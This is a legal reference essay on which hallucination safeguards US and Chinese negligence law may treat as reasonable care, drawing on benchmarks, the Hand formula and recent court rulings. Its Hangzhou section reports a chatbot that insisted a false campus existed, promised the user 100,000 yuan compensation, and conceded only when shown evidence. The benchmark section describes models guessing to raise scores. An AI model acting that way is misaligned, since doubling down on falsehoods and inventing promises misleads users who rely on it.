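# Which hallucination safeguards should count as reasonable care

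## What hallucinations are and what reasonable care means

A hallucination is a statement by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, that the program presents as fact but that is false or has no support in its sources. Suppose a tenant asks the chatbot on a housing website whether her landlord may keep part of her deposit to pay for repainting. The chatbot replies: "No. Section 14 of the city's Rental Code forbids deductions for repainting, and Hallam and Reyes (2019) found that tenants who sue over this win nine times in ten." She sues, loses, and is out the filing fee. (The tenant, the code and the study are inventions.)

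No study by Hallam and Reyes exists. Citing it is a reference failure, which means the cited source does not exist or the answer identifies it wrongly. Section 14 does exist, but it only requires landlords to itemise their deductions and contains nothing about repainting. Citing it is a content failure, which means the source is real but does not support the claim. A suspicious reader can discover the first failure by searching for the study's title, but someone has to read Section 14 to discover the second.

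*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test that makes models cite sources over several rounds of conversation, gives a real example of the subtler kind, a content failure. A model described SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time. Content failures were also much more common than reference failures. On research questions, without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a reference failure in 38.6% of its claims and a content failure in 83.9% (the two overlap). The questions were deliberately hard, and half were built on little-cited papers, so the figures do not indicate failure rates in everyday use.

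Researchers define hallucination differently. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include statements that the source does not contain, even if they are true. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would count only confident errors, which excludes a wrong answer with an honest "I'm not sure" attached. These differences matter for reasonable care because a true but unsupported statement seldom injures anyone, and a hedged error at least gives the reader a reason to check.

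### Why models produce them

The developer, the company that trains a model, first trains it to predict likely text from an enormous body of writing. That writing has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's plain-language article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a pet's birthday, and a wrong date looks just like a right one. For the research paper behind that article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

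Models learn facts poorly when those facts appear rarely in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of birthdays appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the results from 0 to 1 on whether the references were real and relevant. Scores rose with model size and with the number of scholarly works on the topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model whose size they knew, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. At the bottom of the range, models filled in a template instead of recalling references. Eight of the nine political science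 references from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B were the same book with different years. The study is correlational, and the number of published works is only a proxy for what the training data contained. Still, it suggests that errors are more common on obscure subjects, such as a city's rental code, where users are also least able to spot them.

Scoring adds to the problem. Developers refine a model after the first stage and compare versions on standard tests, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing on such a test can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the older o4-mini, which got 24% of the questions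 right, above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which got 22% right. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

### Where a company can intervene

Four technical safeguards apply at different stages between training and the displayed answer. The earliest is abstention training, in which the developer rewards a model for declining to answer when it lacks the information. The developer largely controls this safeguard. In retrieval, the system finds documents when the user asks a question, and the model answers from them. The deployer, the company that builds the model into a product or service for others, usually chooses the documents. Claim verification splits a drafted answer into single claims and checks each against evidence, before or after the user sees the answer. The deployer normally decides whether to pay for it. Named-entity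 caution applies stricter rules to statements about identifiable people and organisations, especially damaging ones. Both companies control it, the developer through training and the deployer through instructions and filters.

The housing website could not have retrained the model it rented, but it could have given the chatbot the text of the Rental Code and run a check that searched for Hallam and Reyes. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, similarly sort causes and remedies by whether they belong to the data, to training or to use. This matters legally because it is hard to call a company careless about a stage it took no part in. Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single method eliminates hallucinations and that combinations do better, so a company that has adopted one safeguard may still have to explain why it left out another.

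### What negligence requires

In common-law countries, a person injured by someone else's carelessness can sue for negligence. In the United States, this is mostly state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty, usually one of reasonable care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused her damage of a kind the law recognises. To prove causation, she has to show that the damage would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could have anticipated the harm.

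Each element could give the tenant trouble. She lost only money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses. A patient who took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would not face that obstacle. Causation may be harder. She has to show that the missing safeguard would, more probably than not, have stopped this particular answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* gives this as the ordinary standard of proof in such suits. If her only evidence is that claim verification catches 30% of false citations, she does not meet that standard.

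Reasonable care is the level of precaution a party must take to avoid being negligent. The standard is objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court asks what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, and a defendant who did his honest best can still fall below that standard. A company therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it sincerely believed its chatbot was reliable. However, the standard does not require the company to prevent everything that could go wrong.

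Under strict liability, a person can be liable even if he took reasonable care. The 2003 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts blasting with driving. Someone who blasts with dynamite pays for any injuries he causes, however careful he was, while a driver pays only for injuries he causes by driving negligently. American law also applies strict liability to commercial sellers of defective products. If a court applied this rule to the chatbot, the tenant would have to prove a defect, but not that anyone was careless.

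"Actual malice" is a standard in US defamation law, which deals with false statements that harm a person's reputation. Defamation suits penalise speech, so the First Amendment limits them. Public officials and other public figures have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, they don't have to prove spite. In most states a private person can win by showing negligence, which depends on what a reasonable defendant would have done rather than on what this defendant knew or suspected. A company that skipped an easy check might therefore be liable to a schoolteacher but not to a senator for the same false sentence.

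### What an error rate can and cannot prove

Releasing a model despite knowing that it will be wrong some percentage of the time does not by itself show carelessness. A plaintiff will want to argue that it does, using the error rates that developers and outside testers publish. But societies permit cars and trucks knowing statistically that a certain number of people will die each year, a choice that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called a "Decision for Accidents". A driver is negligent for failing to take some precaution, and the existence of road deaths does not show that he failed to take one.

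Precautions against hallucination can also make a model less useful. Kalai and colleagues observe that it is easy to build a program that never hallucinates by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would have much use for it. Yona and colleagues simulated a less extreme version, a model without search that is wrong 25% of the time and declines to answer when its confidence is low. To reduce its errors to 5%, it also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much usefulness is lost, and an error rate alone doesn't measure either.

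The rate does help the plaintiff by making the harm foreseeable. A company that has measured how often its chatbot invents citations will struggle to argue that it could not have anticipated the next one.

"Hallucination rate" can also refer to any of several measures. Suppose a model receives ten questions, all about real things. It declines three and answers seven, six of them correctly. An examiner splits the seven answers into 35 claims and finds no support for seven of the claims. These are spread over four answers, because an answer can get the main point right and a detail wrong. Each row below is one such measure.

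| What the examiner counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims among all checked claims | 7 of 35 | 20% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported claim | 4 of 7 | 57% |

The top row is the unsupported-claim rate, the share of checked claims that fail verification. Fan and colleagues use it for law, medicine and research, but count whole responses for computer code. The 25% is the wrong-guess rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes this figure as the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but also counts partial answers in the denominator. OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of all questions. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen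 (2026) use it for the share of questions about non-existent things that a model answers, which cannot be calculated from the ten questions. Across their six main models, all fairly small, this rate ranged from 7.3% to 73.3%.

The wrong-guess rate is the easiest to misread. Suppose the imaginary model improves and answers nine questions correctly and one wrongly. Its wrong-guess rate jumps from 25% to 100%, although the user receives three more correct answers and no more false ones. The same thing happens with real models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, not 81%. A low rate can also mislead. On the current version of the test, the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates a very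 small model. Such a model can score well on this measure by declining often, without knowing much.

For the tenant, the most relevant figure would be the rate of unsupported claims when the website's own chatbot, with whatever documents it had, answered questions about local housing law. None of the public benchmarks here provides that figure, but the website could have measured it by checking a sample of its chatbot's answers.

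## How to test whether a safeguard should be required

To win, the tenant has to name a precaution the housing website failed to take and persuade a court that reasonable care required it. Two old American shipping cases contain most of the reasoning a court would use. Judge Learned Hand wrote both opinions for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

### Radios on tugboats

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey and two barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of strengthening winds. Four other tows took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and at least three of their masters had received the forecast. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* carried only their crews' private radios, which did not work. Only one coastal carrier supplied radios to its tugs.

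The Second Circuit still ruled against the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Hand wrote that common practice usually matches reasonable prudence but never defines it, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a working one would have picked up the evening forecast, which predicted worse weather than the morning's.

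On this reasoning an entire industry can be careless at once, but the court did not need to go that far to decide the case. Hand found no custom either way. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and he thought the owners without them "too slack". A plaintiff who can show that a few chatbot companies already check citations, cheaply and with good results, has facts close to those of this case. The decision is less helpful to a plaintiff who wants a court to condemn something every company does.

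### The formula and its incremental form

Hand stated the test more exactly fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). One afternoon in January 1944, a row of barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug adjusted the ropes. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier without an excuse.

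Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the bargee's absence. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits those precautions is negligent if B is less than P times L. Because tugs were constantly moving barges about in the crowded wartime harbour, Hand considered it fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of its own loss from the sinking. Hand gave no figures for P, L or B. He also left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, which he thought custom might settle.

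Taken literally, the formula would require any precaution that costs less than the whole expected loss (P times L), even one that prevents almost none of it. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) instead compares a precaution's cost with how much it reduces expected harm. The federal appeals court in *Mesman v. Crane Pro Services*, a case about unloading steel sheets, likewise counted only the accidents that the precaution would have prevented. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim) argues that this modern version differs somewhat from the test Hand used. The modern version is still the more sensible test for a company that already has some safeguards and is considering another.

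For hallucinations, the incremental version is this: a company should add a safeguard if the added cost, including the value of useful answers lost, is less than the expected harm that the safeguard prevents. In symbols:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

P₀ is the probability that an answer injures someone under the company's existing safeguards, and P₁ is that probability after the company adds the new safeguard. L is the average loss when an injury happens, and B is the new safeguard's added cost per answer.

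Not every lawyer would count lost answers against a safeguard. Pandya counts what the defendant pays or incurs, but when a chatbot withholds a correct answer, the people harmed are mostly users. In *Harmful Precautions*, Perry (2024) observes that courts and scholars have mostly ignored the harm precautions do, and argues for including it. Perry imagines a bus that runs from a train station to a hospital. Slowing from fifty to thirty miles per hour would cost the driver $50 and spare pedestrians $500 in expected harm, so it looks compulsory. But if the delay also did $600 of harm to patients on board (an assumed figure), slowing down would do more harm than good. Hand seems to have reasoned similarly when he wrote that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", since the burden of staying aboard fell on the employee.

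Suppose the housing website is considering checking every legal citation before it shows an answer. All the figures here are assumptions. One answer in 1,000 causes a tenant a loss, and the average loss is $300, so the expected harm is 30 cents per answer. The check would prevent half of that harm, or 15 cents per answer. Computing and delay would cost 3 cents per answer. The check would also wrongly block 2% of answers, each worth $1 to the person asking, which adds 2 cents. Reasonable care requires the check because it would cost 5 cents per answer and prevent 15 cents of harm.

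If the check wrongly blocks 15% of answers instead of 2%, and nothing else changes, the cost rises to 18 cents and the check should no longer be required. The break-even rate is 12%.

| Assumed amounts per answer | Basic case | Check wrongly blocks 15% | Retrieval already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm before the check | 30¢ | 30¢ | 6¢ |
| Harm that the check prevents | 15¢ | 15¢ | 3¢ |
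| Computing and delay | 3¢ | 3¢ | 3¢ |
| Useful answers lost | 2¢ | 15¢ | 2¢ |
| Total cost of the check | 5¢ | 18¢ | 5¢ |
| Does reasonable care require it? | Yes | No | No |

With 15% of answers blocked, the check would still be required under the literal formula, because 18 cents is less than the full 30 cents of expected harm. The last column shows a case where the chatbot already answers from the text of the Rental Code and this has cut losses to one answer in 5,000, so the check can prevent much less harm. The website should also compare combinations of safeguards, since the check alone might have been a better purchase than retrieval. The size of the loss matters more than any of these factors. If the average loss were $30,000, which is closer to the harm from a wrong drug dose than to a filing fee, reasonable care would require the check in every column.

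Courts seldom do this calculation. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, Wright counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test during five decades as a federal judge, and argues that Hand never applied it. Wright thinks courts decide cases based on the parties' rights and the relationship between them. The formula can still show which missing fact would change the answer.

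Adding up a safeguard's burden over all users can also hide who bears it. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* discusses a suit by a plaintiff named Calles over a cigarette lighter without a child lock. She argued that the lock would have cost each buyer a few cents, while the expected loss to a buyer with children was orders of magnitude higher. Similarly, a two-second delay may add up to a large total across millions of answers, but it would not matter to any single user, while losing her filing fee would matter to the tenant.

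Even when a company passes the test, its users still bear some losses. In the basic case, tenants bear the 15 cents of expected harm per answer that remain after the check. This remaining risk is one reason some people prefer strict liability. Weil criticizes the formula in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*.

### A safer design the company could have used

The tenant might instead sue over the chatbot as a defective product. Sellers of defective products can be strictly liable, but reasonableness still matters when the alleged defect is in the design. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* quotes its rule that a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and omitting it leaves the product not reasonably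 safe.

So the tenant, as plaintiff, has to describe a better product, not just complain that the chatbot makes things up. She could propose, say, the same chatbot with a citation check, and would have to show that this version would have been safer and still worth using.

A plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone sold the better design. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, expert testimony that the maker could reasonably have adopted it by the time of sale is enough. A company therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors' chatbots were equally bad. But a technique that researchers invented a year after the sale does not help the plaintiff. The commentary allows a possible exception, which would cover few chatbots, for products so dangerous and so useless that no reasonable person who understood the risks would use them.

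Not every state requires an alternative design. The older rival test is whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. In *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, Clune (2024) reports that about half the states have eliminated or restricted that test in favour of weighing risk against usefulness. Henderson and Twerski helped write the alternative-design requirement as the Restatement's reporters, and in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* they defend it as the majority position. They accept that consumer expectations are relevant when weighing risk against usefulness. Those expectations are hard to determine for chatbots, because companies advertise a knowledgeable assistant and then warn in small print that it makes mistakes.

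A court also has to accept that a chatbot is a product. *The Listener's First Amendment* reports that one court did so at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, when the judge let design-defect claims against the chatbot service Character.AI proceed.

### When a court overrules a whole profession

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court rejected a practice that ophthalmologists agreed on, whereas tug owners had disagreed about radios. Experts for both sides testified that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because perhaps one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Barbara Helling had been seeing the same ophthalmologists about her contact lenses since 1959. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, which had already taken nearly all her peripheral vision.

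The doctors won at trial, but the Supreme Court reversed and ruled them negligent without leaving the question to a jury. The majority reasoned that the test was simple, relatively cheap and harmless, and would have revealed the disease. The majority also quoted Hand's statement that a whole calling may lag in adopting new and available devices.

The court did no arithmetic, but the formula shows when reasonable care would require the test. Suppose that losing one's sight costs $1 million and that the test always catches the disease in time. Testing one young patient then prevents $40 of expected loss, so reasonable care would require a $10 test but not a $50 one. The cost of the test must include follow-up examinations for healthy people with high readings.

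Critics objected to the decision partly because of those follow-ups. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, pointed out that high pressure does not always mean glaucoma, that normal pressure does not rule it out, and that the instrument can injure the cornea. Blood counts, urinalysis and many other tests are also cheap and simple, so the court's reasoning might oblige doctors to run them all on every patient. Peizer feared more "defensive medicine", which is testing to avoid lawsuits. Even Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, found it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had done what their profession prescribed. He thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability.

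Later medical reviews make the court's confidence look premature. In 2005 a government-sponsored panel could not make a definitive recommendation about glaucoma screening, though supporters of screening contested its conclusion, as Scientific American's *Turning a Blind Eye* reported. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force found insufficient evidence for screening adults, according to KevinMD's *Open-angle glaucoma* (2022), a commentary that disputes the task force's reasoning. Neither panel was considering a patient who had complained about her eyes for years. But the court treated the test's ability to detect glaucoma as proof that routine testing does more good than harm, which has to be shown separately.

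Washington's legislature passed a statute in 1975 to undo *Helling*, but the Washington Supreme Court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, that the decision survived. The majority noted that the draft statute measured doctors by the skill their colleagues "practiced", while the final text used the skill their colleagues "possessed", which can include skill they don't use. Two justices thought this reading was plainly contrary to what the legislature wanted. The same court later read another statute as adopting *Helling*'s principles, according to LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth*.

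*Helling* is unusual for medicine, where courts have traditionally let the profession set the standard of care. Peizer attributes this deference partly to jurors' inability to judge technical questions and partly to an assumption that doctors' customs reflect concern for patients, while the profit motive often determines business customs. Jurors may find language models as hard to understand as eye disease. But a chatbot company's motives are more like a tug owner's than a doctor's, so it can expect less deference.

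### Five questions

The court in *Gates* approved a jury instruction that listed the tests' cost, ease of administration, risk to the patient and reliability. Most of these factors also apply to software, and the shipping and product cases add timing and custom. The resulting five questions are this reference's own, and none of these courts has adopted them.

1. Has anyone independent measured the safeguard's effect, on tasks like the deployed one? The answer supplies the fall in P. A developer's own score on trivia questions is weak evidence about a city's rental code. *Helling* shows what can happen when judges fill the gap themselves.
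2. What does it cost in money and delay? The useful figure is the added cost per answer, for this defendant. Five seconds may be unbearable in a phone conversation and trivial in a research report.
3. What does it break? A safeguard may withhold correct answers, flag true statements as false or introduce errors of its own. The cautious model that Yona and colleagues simulated would do badly here, since it gave up about half of its correct answers.
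4. Could this defendant have used it then? The housing website had no means of retraining a rented model. The date matters as well, because courts often decide cases years after the events, as Och, in *Negligence & AI*, notes, and by then both the technology and industry practice have moved on.
5. How many comparable firms use it? Comparable means similar in size, stakes and kind of product. A tutoring app is a poor guide to what a medical chatbot should do.

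If the defendant could not have used the safeguard, the inquiry ends. Otherwise, the court puts the safeguard's effect, its cost and what it breaks into the formula. A safeguard whose effect nobody has measured will usually fail, because the plaintiff can't show what it would have prevented. Other firms' practice is evidence on all these points. Wide adoption suggests that companies with inside knowledge found the safeguard worth its cost. Rare adoption is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may not work or the industry may have lagged, as the tug owners did. A court can tell which only by checking the measurements.

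### Whether companies should owe a duty of accuracy

The five questions presuppose that ordinary negligence is the right framework. Some scholars think it is too lenient on AI companies, and others think it is too strict.

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a new legal duty for providers to reduce "careless speech", meaning subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers delivered in a confident tone. They worry about careless speech more than glaring fabrications, and expect it to damage science, education and shared knowledge gradually. They find that European law contains few duties to tell the truth, and that these mostly bind particular sectors, professions or state institutions. The most promising precedent they identify is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable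 for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Their proposed duty would also make providers draw on more plural and representative sources, with the public involved through open, democratic processes.

Negligence law has trouble with small harms spread across many people. If a million people each come away with a slightly wrong idea of history, none of them has a loss to sue over, and L, the size of the loss, is close to zero for any one answer. A regulator could still act in such cases.

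The best reply is Bambauer's point in *Negligent AI Speech* that careless speech has always existed on a very large scale. People constantly give each other bad advice, and the internet has already forced courts to work out when anyone should pay for it. James's summary of the article, also titled *Negligent AI Speech*, reports Bambauer's conclusion that courts should start by presuming that AI output deserves the same treatment as Google search results or mass media products. This is persuasive against a general duty of truth, which would need someone to decide what is true on every contested subject. It is less persuasive against the tenant, because a page of search results would have shown her some sources to compare, whereas the chatbot gave her a single answer to her question and invented a study to support it.

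Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, would hold developers to a lower standard than ordinary negligence in defamation cases. They argue that hallucinations are inevitable and sometimes even desirable, so the law should give them "breathing space", a phrase from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court decision behind the actual malice standard. According to the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, the justices reasoned that error is unavoidable in free debate and that fear of ruinous damages leads people to censor themselves. Under Lidsky and Daves's proposal, developers would have to warn users how common and how risky hallucinations are, and keep search records for a limited time so that victims can prove harm to their reputations. A developer that did both would count as a distributor of information, more like a bookshop than an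 author. Users who carelessly passed on a defamatory hallucination would be held responsible, as bad journalists are.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) raise the strongest objections in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that the law tolerates some false speech so that people aren't afraid to speak, but a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened. They add that in product cases a warning does not excuse careless design. The tenant's case supports this, because a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes would not have told her that Section 14 was one of them. Although hallucinations in general are inevitable, particular ones can be avoided, as a single search would have exposed Hallam and Reyes.

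They propose holding the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards of conduct, usually reasonable care. Because a language model doesn't investigate its sources before publishing, they compare it to a badly designed product rather than a negligent journalist. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly, keep updating their systems and warn users. The five questions fit most easily with this approach.

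Programs cannot be frightened into silence, but a company that expects to pay for wrong answers may train its model to refuse more questions. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect a defamer merely because an audience wants to hear the defamation. That is true, but it does not help the user who loses a correct answer, so the test has to count such losses against requiring a safeguard. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) takes a middle position, that even if the output itself is not protected speech, the First Amendment still applies, less stringently, when the government regulates tools that help people speak.

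The other weak point is that a company can know little in advance about what will count as "reasonable." Och expects American courts to piece the standard together from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony, with inconsistent results across jurisdictions. The main attraction of Lidsky and Daves's scheme is certainty, because a company knows whether it has posted a warning and kept its records. Their record-keeping duty makes sense even for people who reject the breathing space. Without a log of what the chatbot told the tenant and which documents it was given, neither side could show whether a check would have caught the error.

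## What courts have accepted and rejected as reasonable care

Between May 2025 and July 2026, courts in Georgia, Hangzhou, Munich and Delaware ruled on false statements from chatbots and AI search tools. Only the Georgia and Hangzhou courts decided whether the company had taken reasonable care, and both found that it had. As far as the published accounts show, neither weighed the cost of a particular safeguard against the harm it would have prevented.

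### Georgia: a standard that nobody contested

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights site AmmoLand.com, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an advocacy group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. Then he opened a new chat and gave it only a link. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT first replied that it could not read documents on the internet. When Riehl pasted the link again, ChatGPT summarised a fictitious lawsuit about embezzlement from the foundation. On his third try, it named Mark Walters as the defendant.

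Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, had never managed the foundation's money. Riehl sat on its board and knew him well. Riehl took about an hour and a half to establish that the accusation was false, and he never published it, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court granted OpenAI summary judgment in a defamation case, ruling that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. She found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, citing its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce hallucinations and its "robust and recurrent warnings" to users, as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, had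 described the efforts as training on enormous amounts of data and then fine-tuning with human feedback. The warnings appeared at sign-up, in the terms of use and under the text box, where users could read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

This was thin evidence about safeguards. OpenAI's brief gave no figure for how far human feedback had reduced false statements. The version Riehl used had no internet connection, so it could not retrieve anything. White also said, and nobody contradicted him, that a developer could not feasibly monitor the accuracy of answers in real time and that intervening would undercut a language model's main benefit of producing new text within seconds.

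Under Georgia law, a publisher is negligent if it uses less skill and care than its profession normally does, and Walters had to show what that normal standard was. OpenAI had argued in a separate section of its brief that he could not. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) wrongly replied that OpenAI "has not argued that it was not at least negligent". He added that negligence was in any case a question for the jury. He offered no expert and described no better chatbot. At the hearing, according to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements".

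Cason rejected that argument. In a passage Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she wrote that such a rule would be strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". She was right, for the same reason that a published error rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But her answer addresses only the claim that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself, and the question of whether OpenAI should have added a particular precaution never came up.

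*Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024) advised the court that a plaintiff making such a claim should identify either a reasonable alternative design that was feasible when the developer built the model or a specific failure to supervise the model after release. Musser, Wang and Karr wrote on behalf of a New York University law clinic that supported neither side, and Walters had their advice three and a half weeks before he filed his own brief. Their example of supervision was the use of filters that block statements about particular people, which OpenAI seems to have used several times. They were unsure whether OpenAI could have prevented this particular output.

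There was at least one candidate safeguard. ChatGPT at first correctly replied that it could not open the link. A version that gave the same reply each time Riehl repeated the link would not have invented a lawsuit. An expert could have testified about whether this was practicable in 2023, what it would have cost and how many legitimate requests it would have blocked. The court would then have had to consider a missing safeguard similar to a tug's lack of a working radio.

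How Cason's reasoning fits with *The T.J. Hooper*, where an industry's common practice did not settle what reasonable care required, is less clear. OpenAI relied on a Georgia decision, *Gettner v. Fitzgerald*, under which the profession itself sets the standard for publishers "to a substantial degree". That treats publishers more like doctors than like tug owners. But the profession does not set the standard entirely, and Cason did not have to decide what would happen if a plaintiff proved that the entire industry had neglected a cheap and effective precaution. "Industry-leading" safeguards are better than competitors' but could still lack such a precaution, just as the best-equipped tug on the coast could have lacked a radio.

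Goldman also objects that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. He expects expensive disputes over what the industry is and whether a defendant should have adopted newer methods that work better than the prevailing ones. Those disputes would be worthwhile because they concern the evidence that was missing here.

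AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the ruling on the grounds that it will lead companies to warn users and invest in reducing errors, and journalists to check what chatbots tell them. The ruling does encourage companies to invest, but the incentive is poorly targeted. A developer that spent heavily on training but skipped a check costing a fraction of a cent could make the same showing as OpenAI did, unless the plaintiff produced evidence about the check.

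The finding on care was also unnecessary to the result. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, which was enough to end the case. She also held that Walters was a public figure who had not shown actual malice, and that he could recover nothing because he had conceded at his deposition that he was not claiming any harm. The ruling came from a county trial court, so it does not bind other courts. Nataly Tedone, writing for the media-law site Inforrm a year later, expects the real test to come from cases where people rely on the falsehood and it spreads widely.

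### Hangzhou: the market average

According to the newspaper account *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任* ("Is There Liability When AI Provides False Information?", 2026), the Chinese case began in June 2025, when a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan. The answer contained false information about one of the college's campuses. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. It admitted the error only after he supplied admissions information from the college's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

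He lost. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026. But the court's own notice appeared on 29 December 2025 and described the judgment as already in effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a summary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The judgment therefore dates from December 2025 at the latest.

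The court first dismissed the promise of compensation. A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and nothing showed that the company had meant to make one through it. (In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, by contrast, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer about the airline's own fares.)

The court then chose fault over strict product liability, so the user had to prove fault. The fullest account of its reasons is Song and Wu (2026), *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report in the *People's Court Daily*, the newspaper of China's Supreme People's Court. The judges classed the chatbot as a service because it had no single specific use and no workable standard for quality inspection, its text was not normally very dangerous, and the company could not adequately foresee or control what it would generate. They also worried that strict liability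 would hold back the industry.

The judges then described three duties. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law forbids, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the technical measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comments Song and Wu include, explains that a provider that generates forbidden content is at fault simply because the content appeared. For accuracy, the provider owes only reasonable efforts, which depend on the state of the technology and on how much the content could affect people.

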